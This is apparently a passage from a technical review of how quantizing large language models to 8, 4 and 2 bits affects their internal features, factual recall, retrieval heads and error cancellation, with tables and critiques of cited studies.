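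Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit, and $D$ holds the feature directions, the new activation is

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Only the edited feature changes, and the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct stays in place. Repeating the experiment this way on a quantized model would show whether its degraded features influence the output.

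There is some evidence that many of the features that quantization degrades could be ones the model barely relies on. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features that reappear in nearly every training run and, separately, four times as many that almost never reappear, to compensate for how rarely those fire. Removing the reproducible features harmed the model's predictions much more. More of the reproducible features also had a very high average activation when they fired, and in Duan's tests strongly activating features were the most likely to survive rounding. Firing rates are evidence against the idea, since the features that fail to reappear fire less often and frequent features were more likely to degrade. Testing the idea directly would require scoring the same features for both reproducibility and survival.

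Someone who relies on only a few features does not need to check all 7,144. With access to both models, they can compare the strength of those features' activations as well as their correlation. With only the quantized model, they can still test whether a feature's description holds. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying the description on new examples, including ones that look similar but should not activate the feature. For the weapons monitor, these could include a museum's notes on medieval swords or a news report about an arms treaty. If the feature activates as strongly on these as on real requests for weapons, the monitor needs a new threshold or a different feature, whether or not quantization caused the problem.

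## Factual recall at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Changes to neurons and features matter most when the model can no longer recall a fact it could before. Short factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" are a convenient test because they have one right answer, which the model has to supply from its weights. Researchers can also track the score of "Paris" through the layers to see where it weakens.

Quantizing a model to 8 bits has almost no effect on its recall of facts, and at 4 bits it can still recall most of them. At 2 bits, common methods such as GPTQ can destroy recall completely, and evidence from inside the models suggests that this is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer at 4 bits.

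### Small losses at 8 and 4 bits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 9,696 questions from LRE, a dataset of facts such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. They downloaded GPTQ and AWQ builds and used the bitsandbytes library. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3-8B |
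|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 63.25 | 73.08 | 77.62 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 63.01 | 73.06 | 76.95 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 63.22 | 73.03 | (not tested) |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 60.72 | 70.33 | 72.19 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 60.60 | 70.61 | 71.83 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 60.10 | 25.20 | 71.39 |

The paper labels Llama's GPTQ build as 4-bit in one place and 8-bit in another. It is probably 4-bit, since it lost about as much factual recall as the other 4-bit builds.

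At 8 bits, no model lost more than 0.7 points. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen model lost about 3 points and Llama about 6. There is only slight evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models in a family lose more. With AWQ, the 7-billion-weight model lost 2.65 points and the 14-billion-weight model lost 2.47, but with 4-bit bitsandbytes the larger model lost slightly more.

The 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B is an exception that the paper doesn't explain. It named 1 percent of people's mothers correctly, compared with 59 percent at full precision. But it did nearly as well as the full-precision model on a second set of facts, so it probably hadn't lost its knowledge. A fault in that one run, such as a wrong prompt format or a numerical error, seems more likely.

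Quantization reduces recall of some kinds of facts more than others. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 100 percent on capital cities, but its score fell from 49 to 39 percent on chief executives and from 39 to 32 percent on people's mothers. Wang and colleagues observe that the losses were mostly larger where the original model already made many mistakes. Exceptions include the evolutions of Pokémon characters, where the score fell from 100 to 89 percent.

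Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested more directly whether rare facts are more fragile. They rounded activations to 4 bits in each of four models and checked which questions the other three could answer at full precision. The quantized models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the others knew as one that all of them knew. Each model lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained, so quantization removed knowledge and did not just change which questions the model answered correctly. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact.

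### Where in the network the answer weakens

To locate the loss, Wang and colleagues scored how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. The score is the increase in the log-probability of the correct token $w$ that the neuron causes. If $h$ is the residual stream before the neuron acts and $v_j$ is what neuron $j$ adds to it, the score can be written as

$$c_j = \log p(w \mid h + v_j) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

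For example, a neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.12 scores log(0.12/0.10) = 0.18. A neuron that lowers the probability has a negative score.

They set a threshold at the 300th-highest score among feed-forward neurons in the full-precision model, then counted the neurons in each quantized model that exceeded it. The counts fell in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, most clearly in the last layers. Like Singh and Sajjad's counts, these don't show whether the same neurons remained important.

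In Qwen2.5-7B, the summed contribution scores for each of the final two layers fell sharply under every quantization method. In Llama3-8B, the layer totals fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the final ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two families store facts differently. Their overall conclusion, that quantization mainly affects the last layers, fits Qwen better than Llama.

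These scores show where support for the answer weakens, which may not be where the damage starts. Rounding errors carry forward through the layers, so a neuron in the last layer can contribute less even if its own weights were rounded with almost no error. The analysis also covered only four relations, which Wang and colleagues chose because accuracy had dropped on them. A comparison with relations where accuracy held steady would show whether support from the same layers weakens there too without changing the answer.

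### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother is Lula. Wang and colleagues used a dataset called TwoHop-Fact to test each step separately and then both together. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

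| Model and version | First step | Second step | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full precision | 25.03 | 39.07 | 20.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 22.07 | 38.89 | 18.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full precision | 35.23 | 40.45 | 24.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 32.22 | 45.19 | 23.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | 24.69 | 35.61 | 21.80 |
| Llama3-8B, full precision | 7.79 | 21.39 | 4.45 |
| Llama3-8B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4.94 | 27.44 | 3.14 |
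| Llama3-8B, AWQ | 22.35 | 37.79 | 19.56 |

Wang and colleagues report that quantization reduced accuracy by up to 30.08 percent on the first step but by only 4.25 percent on average on the second. The 30.08 percent is a relative loss from the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points. The small second-step average combines losses and gains, since Qwen2.5-14B lost nearly 5 points on that step with AWQ and gained nearly 5 with GPTQ.

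For Qwen2.5-7B, recall fell by an average of only 0.77 percentage points across the five quantized versions and three kinds of question. However, its 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes versions have identical scores to two decimal places on all three tests, as do those of Qwen2.5-14B. Rounding to 4 bits and to 8 bits would rarely produce six exact matches, so one set of results may have been entered twice. If so, the paper's finding that bitsandbytes preserves recall best is less certain at 4 bits.

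Recall sometimes improved after quantization, and Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may help. The largest improvement, in Llama3-8B, probably has another cause. The full-precision model scored only 4.45 percent on the combined questions, although it had done best of the three on single facts. Both bitsandbytes versions scored below 4 percent, while the GPTQ and AWQ versions scored around 20 percent.

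The bitsandbytes library usually quantizes the original files as it loads them, while another publisher made the GPTQ and AWQ builds. A difference in the tokenizer settings or prompt format between the two sources would explain this split better than rounding noise, though this is a guess. The rises in Qwen2.5 were much smaller and occurred in only some builds, so they are weak evidence that quantization can help.

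### A weaker answer at 4 bits and no answer at 2

Zhou and colleagues examined factual recall below 4 bits. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on facts from Pararel, a dataset covering 39 kinds of relation, and repeated the main tests on three other models. They quantized the models with GPTQ, using one scale for every 128 weights.

At 4 bits, Llama failed to recall 2,116 of the 7,777 facts that it recalled at full precision, or 27 percent. Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each lost about 12 percent. These figures exclude any facts that the models recalled only at 4 bits. At 2 bits, Llama's accuracy fell to zero.

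When the 4-bit model was wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model mostly produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. Asking for several candidates would therefore often turn up the right answer at 4 bits, but would not help at 2 bits.

The logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at each layer, showed that the probability of the correct answer still rose in the middle and later layers of the 4-bit model, but less than in the original, and another token overtook it. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer.

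The pattern extends beyond recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.42 percent at full precision, 61.44 at 4 bits, 49.11 at 3 bits and 24.18 at 2 bits. On school mathematics problems, it scored 56.79, 51.33, 10.16 and 0.99 percent at the same precisions. The 2-bit model often wrote meaningless numbers or repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

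### Patching in full-precision activations

Zhou and colleagues then patched full-precision activations into the quantized models, using the 2,116 facts that the 4-bit model had lost. For "The capital of France is", they could replace the activation at "France" in an early layer with the full-precision one.

In the 4-bit model, patching the last token of the subject in the early layers clearly raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could still retrieve the fact when they received a clean input. In the 2-bit model, the same patch had almost no effect.

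They also set activations to zero to see which ones the answer depended on. The 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the original, though less strongly. The results for the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern, which they take as a sign that its computation had broken down. This evidence is weak because the test measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. At 2 bits that probability was already near zero, so setting any activation to zero could not have lowered it much.

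### Attention, neurons and directions

The next tests compared the components of the quantized models with those of the original. Most of these figures also come from facts that the 4-bit model could no longer recall.

| Measure | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention (normalized entropy) | slightly above the original | high in every layer |
| Gate inputs that changed sign | few | over 30% |
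| Overlap of the most active 1% of neurons (Jaccard index) | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of feed-forward output | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of the main activation directions | above 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of the error with the original directions | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

Attention heads in the 2-bit model spread their attention widely and no longer focused on the same tokens as in the original model. Attention in the 4-bit model stayed close to the original.

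A sign-flip rate of 30 percent could mean that the quantized model's gates have almost no relation to the original's. If 80 percent of the gate inputs are negative in both models, two unrelated sets of gate inputs would differ in sign 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. With AWQ at 2 bits, the rate reached nearly 80 percent in the middle layers. Random noise around zero would flip at most about half the signs, so this suggests a systematic shift in the gate inputs.

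The 2-bit model kept a little of the original pattern of active neurons. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so the most active 1 percent contains 143. A Jaccard index of 0.1 means that the original and 2-bit models share about 26 of these, compared with one or two by chance. More than four in five of the original model's most active neurons were therefore no longer in the top 1 percent.

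Representational similarity, measured with CKA, showed the same contrast. The 4-bit model's layers still corresponded to those of the original, while the 2-bit model's layers hardly did. To look more closely, Zhou and colleagues found the 50 directions along which each model's activations vary most. If the columns of $V_{fp}$ and $V_q$ hold these directions for the full-precision and quantized models, their overlap is

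$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \sigma_i\left(V_{fp}^{\top}V_q\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix product. The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common.

They applied the same formula to the error, which is the quantized activation minus the original one. At 2 bits, the error had an overlap of about 0.8 with the original directions, and they concluded that the error directly interferes with the model's main features. At 4 bits, the overlap was about 0.3, which they compared to random noise.

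Both conclusions go somewhat too far. We would partly expect the error to line up with the signal if the signal disappeared. If the original activation is (4, 0) and the quantized one is (0, 1), the error is (−4, 1), which points almost opposite to the original. At 4 bits, an overlap of 0.3 is much higher than chance. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random set of 50 directions would have an overlap of about 50/4,096 = 0.012. The 4-bit error is less concentrated in the important directions, but it isn't spread evenly over all directions.

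### Signal degradation and computation collapse

Zhou and colleagues use these results to distinguish two kinds of failure. In signal degradation, the network still computes in roughly the same way, but rounding errors accumulate until the signal for the right answer is too weak for the model to output it. In computation collapse, important components in the early layers stop working, so the later layers never receive the information in a usable form. The 4-bit GPTQ models showed signal degradation, and the 2-bit models showed computation collapse.

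Signal degradation can still affect users severely. Zhou and colleagues classify their 3-bit AWQ model as a case of signal degradation because the answer still builds up in its later layers. But the 3-bit model they tested on school mathematics solved only 10 percent of the problems, so it would be useless for that purpose even if its internal patterns were mostly intact.

The patching result is the strongest evidence for the distinction, because a similarity score can't show whether the problem lies in an activation or in the layers that use it. When the 4-bit model gave the wrong answer, its feed-forward output had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, but that score alone doesn't show whether the output was close enough. Patching in the correct activation raised the probability of the right answer, which shows that the later 4-bit layers could still use it.

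The failed patch at 2 bits is weaker evidence than the successful one at 4 bits. It replaced the state of only one token, and the others were still badly damaged, so even working layers might not have recovered the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the first layers at 4 or 8 bits and the later ones at 2 bits, which gave the 2-bit layers good inputs at every token. The cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.9 in the first layers and collapsed as soon as the signal entered the 2-bit layers. Together, the two tests make it likely that the 2-bit layers themselves had failed.

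### Repairing a 4-bit model without training

If the 4-bit components still work, the model should be repairable without retraining. Zhou and colleagues first looked for the source of the damage by quantizing only the first layer, then the first two, and so on, with the rest at full precision. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most of the accuracy was lost in the first few layers. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the loss built up evenly.

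This helps explain why Wang and colleagues saw support for the answer weaken in the middle and later layers of a similar Llama model. The early layers may have caused the weakening.

The repair had two steps. In the first, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at 8 bits, which raised the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight. For Qwen3 and Gemma, they instead kept more precision for groups of weights with extreme outliers, at an average of 4.1 bits. In the second step, they found the layer with the most confident prediction and amplified its logits by a factor $\alpha$, so that later noise was less likely to override the answer.

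| Model | Recovered by protecting weights | Recovered by both steps | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.91% | 75.19% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.86% | 81.26% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.24% | 79.88% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.85% | 64.08% | 2 |

These percentages cover only facts that the ordinary 4-bit model had answered wrongly, so its score on them is zero by definition. Almost any other 4-bit build would get some of them right. An AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.17 percent of them correctly without any repair. The 75 percent for Llama is therefore more fairly compared with about 28 percent than with zero, which is still a large improvement.

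The results also don't show whether the repair damages recall of facts that the 4-bit model already recalled correctly. If it damages none, the repaired Llama would recall 93 percent of the 7,777 facts, up from 73 percent. Protecting two layers is unlikely to do much harm, but amplifying one layer's prediction is riskier because later layers sometimes correct a confident mistake. The amplification factor also ranged from 2 to 9, so users would have to tune it for each model and check that it doesn't make ordinary text worse.

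The repair may not carry over to models that also round their activations. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 4-bit activations damaged both recall of stored facts and retrieval from the prompt. They tried five ways to repair or explain the damage, and none worked. However, a better rotation before rounding reduced Qwen3-4B's drop on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0 points.

### How quickly 2-bit damage builds up

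Zhou and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test at 2 bits. The table shows Llama's accuracy on the facts it had kept at 4 bits and on those it had lost.

| Layers at 2 bits | Facts kept at 4 bits | Facts lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First layer | 65.47% | 15.03% |
| First two | 41.65% | 5.29% |
| First three | 24.66% | 2.50% |
| First four | 10.72% | 1.04% |
| First six | 2.51% | 0.38% |

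With only the first two layers at 2 bits, the model lost more than half of even its sturdier facts, and the 30 full-precision layers that followed could not recover them. The table fits a rapid build-up of damage better than the instantaneous damage Zhou and colleagues describe. The model still answered almost two thirds of the sturdier facts with only the first layer at 2 bits, and its accuracy was close to zero only once six layers were.

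Reducing some weights to 2 bits harmed recall less than reducing others. When only the query and key weights, which determine the tokens each attention head attends to, were at 2 bits throughout the network, the model still recalled 48.91 percent of the facts it had lost at 4 bits. With only the last matrix of each feed-forward block at 2 bits, it recalled 4.16 percent. A mixed-precision build could therefore save memory by using fewer bits for the query and key weights than for the feed-forward weights.

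Protecting sensitive weights did not repair the 2-bit models, and neither did EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices. Zhou and colleagues give no figures for these attempts. They conclude that a collapsed model must be reconstructed, for example through fine-tuning.

### 2-bit models that do not collapse

Other quantization methods avoid the collapse. In *SignRoundV2*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several 2-bit versions of Llama2-70B on five general tasks and estimated the processor time that some of the methods need.

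| Method | Average accuracy | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit) | 72.41% | (not needed) |
| GPTQ | 34.38% | (not given) |
| AWQ | 35.49% | (not given) |
| SignRoundV2 | 68.82% | 6 |
| AQLM | 70.84% | 336 |
| QuIP# | 70.91% | 270 |

Every quantized row has the same bit width and original model, but the scores range from less than half of the original model's score to nearly equal to it. Whether a model collapses at 2 bits therefore depends on the quantization method.

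QuIP# and AQLM store several weights together using a shared list of patterns, then tune the model. SignRoundV2 keeps an evenly spaced grid like GPTQ's, with the same group size of 128 weights. It learns which way to round each weight and how to set the scales so that the output of each block of the network stays close to the original. A 70-billion-weight model can therefore still work on an evenly spaced 2-bit grid if the method chooses the rounded values well.

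A large model can still perform badly if the quantization method is poor. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama2-70B scored lower than the 7B and 13B versions, which reached 41.56 and 48.29 percent. An earlier study, *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), also found that 2-bit GPTQ left Qwen3 models scoring close to chance and that larger sizes helped only slightly.

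The model that collapsed in the 2026 study can still work at 2 bits. In *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding*, Balın (2026) quantized the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. The method rotates the weights to spread out outliers, then encodes the weights jointly, so that each stored value depends on its neighbours' bits. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks fell from 71.4 to 67.4 percent, and from 77.1 to 74.5 percent for the 70-billion-weight version.

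These results show that a 2-bit model need not collapse. They don't contradict the failed repairs, because Balın and Cheng and colleagues started from the original weights and did not try to repair a collapsed model. Zhou and colleagues also state that neither kind of failure is tied to a particular bit width. It would be useful to run their patching tests on a working 2-bit model to see whether its remaining errors look like signal degradation.

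Smaller models tolerate quantization error less well. In *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026), the best 2-bit method reduced Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score from 59.8 to 51.3 percent and the 1-billion-weight model's from 46.2 to 34.5. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the larger model kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing and the smaller one less than half. The choice of quantization method still matters for models this small. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports that at 2.125 bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 11.01 to 357.69, while a related method, HPTQ, raised it to only 22.58.

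### Lost knowledge behind good average scores

A 2-bit model that avoids collapse may still have lost many facts. In most of the general tasks Balın used, the model chooses the best of a few options, which is easier than producing a name or date from memory. A model might pass such a test, or recognise a true statement, and still be unable to recall the fact unaided.

Perplexity is an even poorer guide to lost knowledge. Tuning lowered perplexity to 9.73 in the 2-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B that scored 51.3 percent on MMLU. That is better than the original model's 10.48, even though the 2-bit version had lost 8.5 points on the exam.

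Knittel, Helbling and Pfister (2026), in *RoleQ*, found a similar gap at even lower precision. They reduced each weight of Qwen3-8B-Base to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, which takes about 1.59 bits per weight. After they briefly adjusted the scales, perplexity was 11.33, up from 6.99, and MMLU was 47.6 percent, down from 76.8. An earlier method with nearly the same number of bits scored 25.9 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

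Knittel and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B's MMLU score from 25.4 to 38.5 percent just by changing which weights share a scale. The bit width stayed the same, so here too it did not determine whether the model kept usable knowledge.

Perplexity still understates the loss of knowledge at 4 bits, though by a smaller margin. With the best settings that Sathyanarayanan and Xu found for 4-bit activations, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 percent. Perplexity ranked settings in the same order as knowledge loss in 33 of 34 comparisons within the same model, so it can help a developer choose between similar builds. A test made up of capital cities and famous people would also understate the loss, because rare facts disappear first.

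## Damaged retrieval heads and compensation by the rest of the network

The answer a language model needs is often already in the prompt, and certain attention heads copy it from there, so the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, damaged these heads and measured how much of the damage reached the output. Other parts of the network compensated for most or all of the damage in small models, but for less than half of it in larger ones.

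### Retrieval, suppression and backup

Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They scored each model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Most of the tests used Pythia, a suite of research models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Before any damage, the margin averaged 4 to 5 logits, and the correct name almost always had the higher logit.

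Retrieval heads attend from the end of the prompt back to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Any of the other heads and feed-forward layers could serve as backups.

When one component fails, later ones can partly compensate by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. If disabling the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcorrected, so disabling the head improved the prediction.

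### Accounting for the damage

Gupta and colleagues break down the change in the margin as follows:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The table explains the terms using values from a test on Pythia-410M, in which the researchers disabled enough retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits.

| Term | Meaning | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Direct contribution lost by the damaged retrieval heads | 0.797 |
| $R$ | Suppression released by the copy-suppression heads | 0.583 |
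| $B$ | Net extra contribution from backup components | 0.161 |
| $N$ | Change due to the final normalization | 0.120 |
| $H$ | Harm at the output, or the fall in the margin | −0.067 |

A head's direct contribution is how far its own output moves the final scores toward "Mary" and away from "John", excluding any effect through later components. If nothing else in the network had changed, the margin would have fallen by the full 0.797. The harm is slightly negative because the rest of the network restored a little more than the heads lost.

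Copy-suppression heads respond to the signal from the retrieval heads. When that signal weakens, they subtract less from the margin, which recovers by $R$. This recovery is usually no larger than the amount they subtracted before the damage.

The backup term $B$ sums increases and decreases in the heads' contributions, so they can partly cancel. If one head contributes 0.3 more after the damage and another contributes 0.2 less, $B$ is only 0.1, even though both heads changed considerably.

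The normalization term arises because the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. If the margin is 4.3, a divisor 2 percent smaller raises it by nearly 0.09. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30 percent of the self-repair they measured.

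The identity holds for every model because $N$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so the findings are the sizes of the terms.

### Ten heads rounded to 4 bits

Gupta and colleagues quantized the ten strongest retrieval heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits and left the rest of the model at full precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16 logits, or about 68 percent of the loss.

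The undamaged model's margin was 4.31, so the output lost about an eighth of that margin, while the heads lost the equivalent of two fifths of it. A test that only checked whether the model predicted "Mary" would probably have shown little or no change.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately used poor rounding in this experiment. They tripled the grid's normal reach on one side, so a range from −1 to 2 would become −1 to 6 and the step would more than double. Nobody would release a model quantized this way. The experiment shows that a network can compensate for rounded heads, but the 1.70 logits are not an estimate of the damage in an ordinary 4-bit build.

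### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where switching off heads had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The 410M model restored about 0.55 logits, more than it had lost. The 12B model restored only about 0.12, leaving 0.38 unrecovered.

A second test used 2,000 new prompts and removed about 0.8 logits. The last column gives the share of the lost contribution that the network restored.

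| Pythia model | Lost ($D$) | Suppression released ($R$) | Backup ($B$) | Harm ($H$) | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.581 | 32% |

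Repair falls sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights and changes much less below and above that range. Only one model was trained at each size, so the drop could be partly due to chance variation in training. Even at 12 billion weights, the harm was only about an eighth of the normal margin, so "brittle" somewhat overstates it.

Gupta and colleagues' proposed explanation is that small models overshoot their final margin and rely on copy-suppression heads to correct this, so they have more suppression to release when retrieval weakens. They used the logit lens to read the margin after every layer. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. Suppression normally removes 1.1 logits at 410M, compared with 0.2 at 12B.

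This explains the 410M model well but not the 1B and 1.4B models, which released almost no suppression in the second test and relied on backup components for nearly all of the repair. The 2.8B model also overshoots, yet it restored less than half of its loss. The overshoot also disappears if the correct name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John".

It is still unclear why backup weakens as models get larger. Some backup remains at 12B, since the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 responding heads from adjusting. They raise the possibility that large models spread the response over many heads whose changes partly cancel.

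In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied most of the positive attention response, yet holding it fixed raised the harm by only 0.10. When the copy-suppression heads were also held fixed, the harm reached 0.82, about equal to the original loss. The suppression heads had probably compensated when the backup head could not respond, so the near-zero release in the table understates how much they can compensate.

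### Quantized and pruned heads

The trend across sizes also held for quantized heads, this time with a grid chosen to minimize rounding error. Harm as a share of the lost contribution rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million weights to 0.98 at 6.7 billion, which makes it less likely that the trend is specific to Pythia.

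The 410M model also compensated less well for rounded heads than for ablated (switched-off) ones. It restored 45 percent of the loss from rounding but over 100 percent of a similar loss from ablation. This might be because an ablated head adds nothing, while a rounded head still adds a distorted signal that later heads may respond to.

The better grid often did little damage. Gupta and colleagues aimed for a loss of about 0.5 logits in each model, but rounding 40 heads to 4 bits in Pythia-1.4B and 170 in Pythia-2.8B did not cause that much. The equal-damage comparison therefore covers losses that decent 4-bit rounding of these heads may not cause.

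For pruning, they switched off half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for "unlucky" ones that included as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible. With these unlucky selections, repair was positive on average but shrank as the models grew. With ordinary random selections, repair stayed close to zero and showed no steady trend with size. Pruning is harder to interpret because it can also remove the heads that would have done the repair.

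### Compensation in fully quantized models

All of these tests use one sentence pattern and older models, and none of the quantization tests rounds more than the retrieval heads. Gupta and colleagues left the copy-suppression heads intact, which an ordinary quantizer would also round. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from newer models with every layer quantized. In Qwen3-32B, simulated NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with one scale for every 16 weights, lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points.

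Something learned in training must limit the error that rounding causes. The usual explanation for the small error is that the rounded weights are close to the originals, but that isn't enough. Chen and colleagues tested it by rounding an untrained copy of the same network with random weights. Its weights changed by almost exactly as much as the trained network's, but the error in the final residual stream was 5.5 times as large.

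They found that each layer's new error tends to point against the error it inherits. If $e$ is the inherited error and $d$ is the error that the layer adds, the squared length of the total is

$$\lVert e + d \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2 + 2\,e \cdot d$$

Suppose $e$ is (3, 0) and $d$ is (−1, 2). Their squared lengths are 9 and 5, so the squared length of their sum would be 14 if the two errors were at right angles. Here the last term, $2e \cdot d$, is −6, so the total is 8. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 layers, this term cancelled about half of what the new errors would otherwise have added.

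When Chen and colleagues removed the cancellation from the middle layers, the final error relative to the signal almost tripled. They also separated the effect of a layer's own rounded weights from the layer's response to a distorted input, and found that nearly all the cancellation came from the response. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 and OLMo models and with the GPTQ and AWQ quantization methods.

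Qwen3-32B is larger than any model in Gupta and colleagues' tests, yet its layers still cancel much of the error from earlier layers, so the decline in repair with model size may not apply to the whole network. The two results are compatible because a model could keep its overall error small while repairing little of the damage to a particular skill.

At about 0.3 percent of text positions, the quantized model's internal state became much larger or smaller than the original's. Including these positions lowered the average share of error cancelled across models from 50 to 30 percent. Even with cancellation, Qwen3-32B's top-ranked token changed at 8 to 13 percent of positions, and the study did not measure the cumulative effect of such changes over a long answer.

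### Model size and tolerance to quantization

Most studies find that larger models tolerate low precision better. *Towards Green AI* (2026) gives the common explanation that larger models have more redundant weights to absorb the noise. But it bases this on models from different families, such as Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi 3.5 Mini, which differ in much more than size.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) is the closest comparison, because it applied GPTQ to whole models from the same Pythia suite. It covers more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and fits the increase in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, with the formula

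$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{T^{0.525}}{P^{0.226}\, b^{5.497}}$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens, $P$ the number of weights and $b$ the bit width. Going from 410 million to 12 billion weights cuts the increase by slightly more than half.

However, every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had much less training per weight. By the formula, a model with ten times the weights and ten times the training text would lose about twice as much from quantization. That prediction is also uncertain, because Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that quantization error depends on the learning rate and other training settings, largely independently of the amount of data.

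In newer tests on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, found that 3-bit quantization changed the output probabilities less in larger models, while 4-bit quantization changed them little at any size. Zhou and colleagues report that larger quantized Qwen3 models score higher at most bit widths, but so do larger unquantized models, so the scores are little evidence of how much each model lost. The evidence that smaller models lose more facts is also slight.

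There are exceptions. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57.4 percent of its accuracy, while two models with 7 and 8 billion weights lost almost none. The larger model used a different quantization method from the other two, which may be the real cause.

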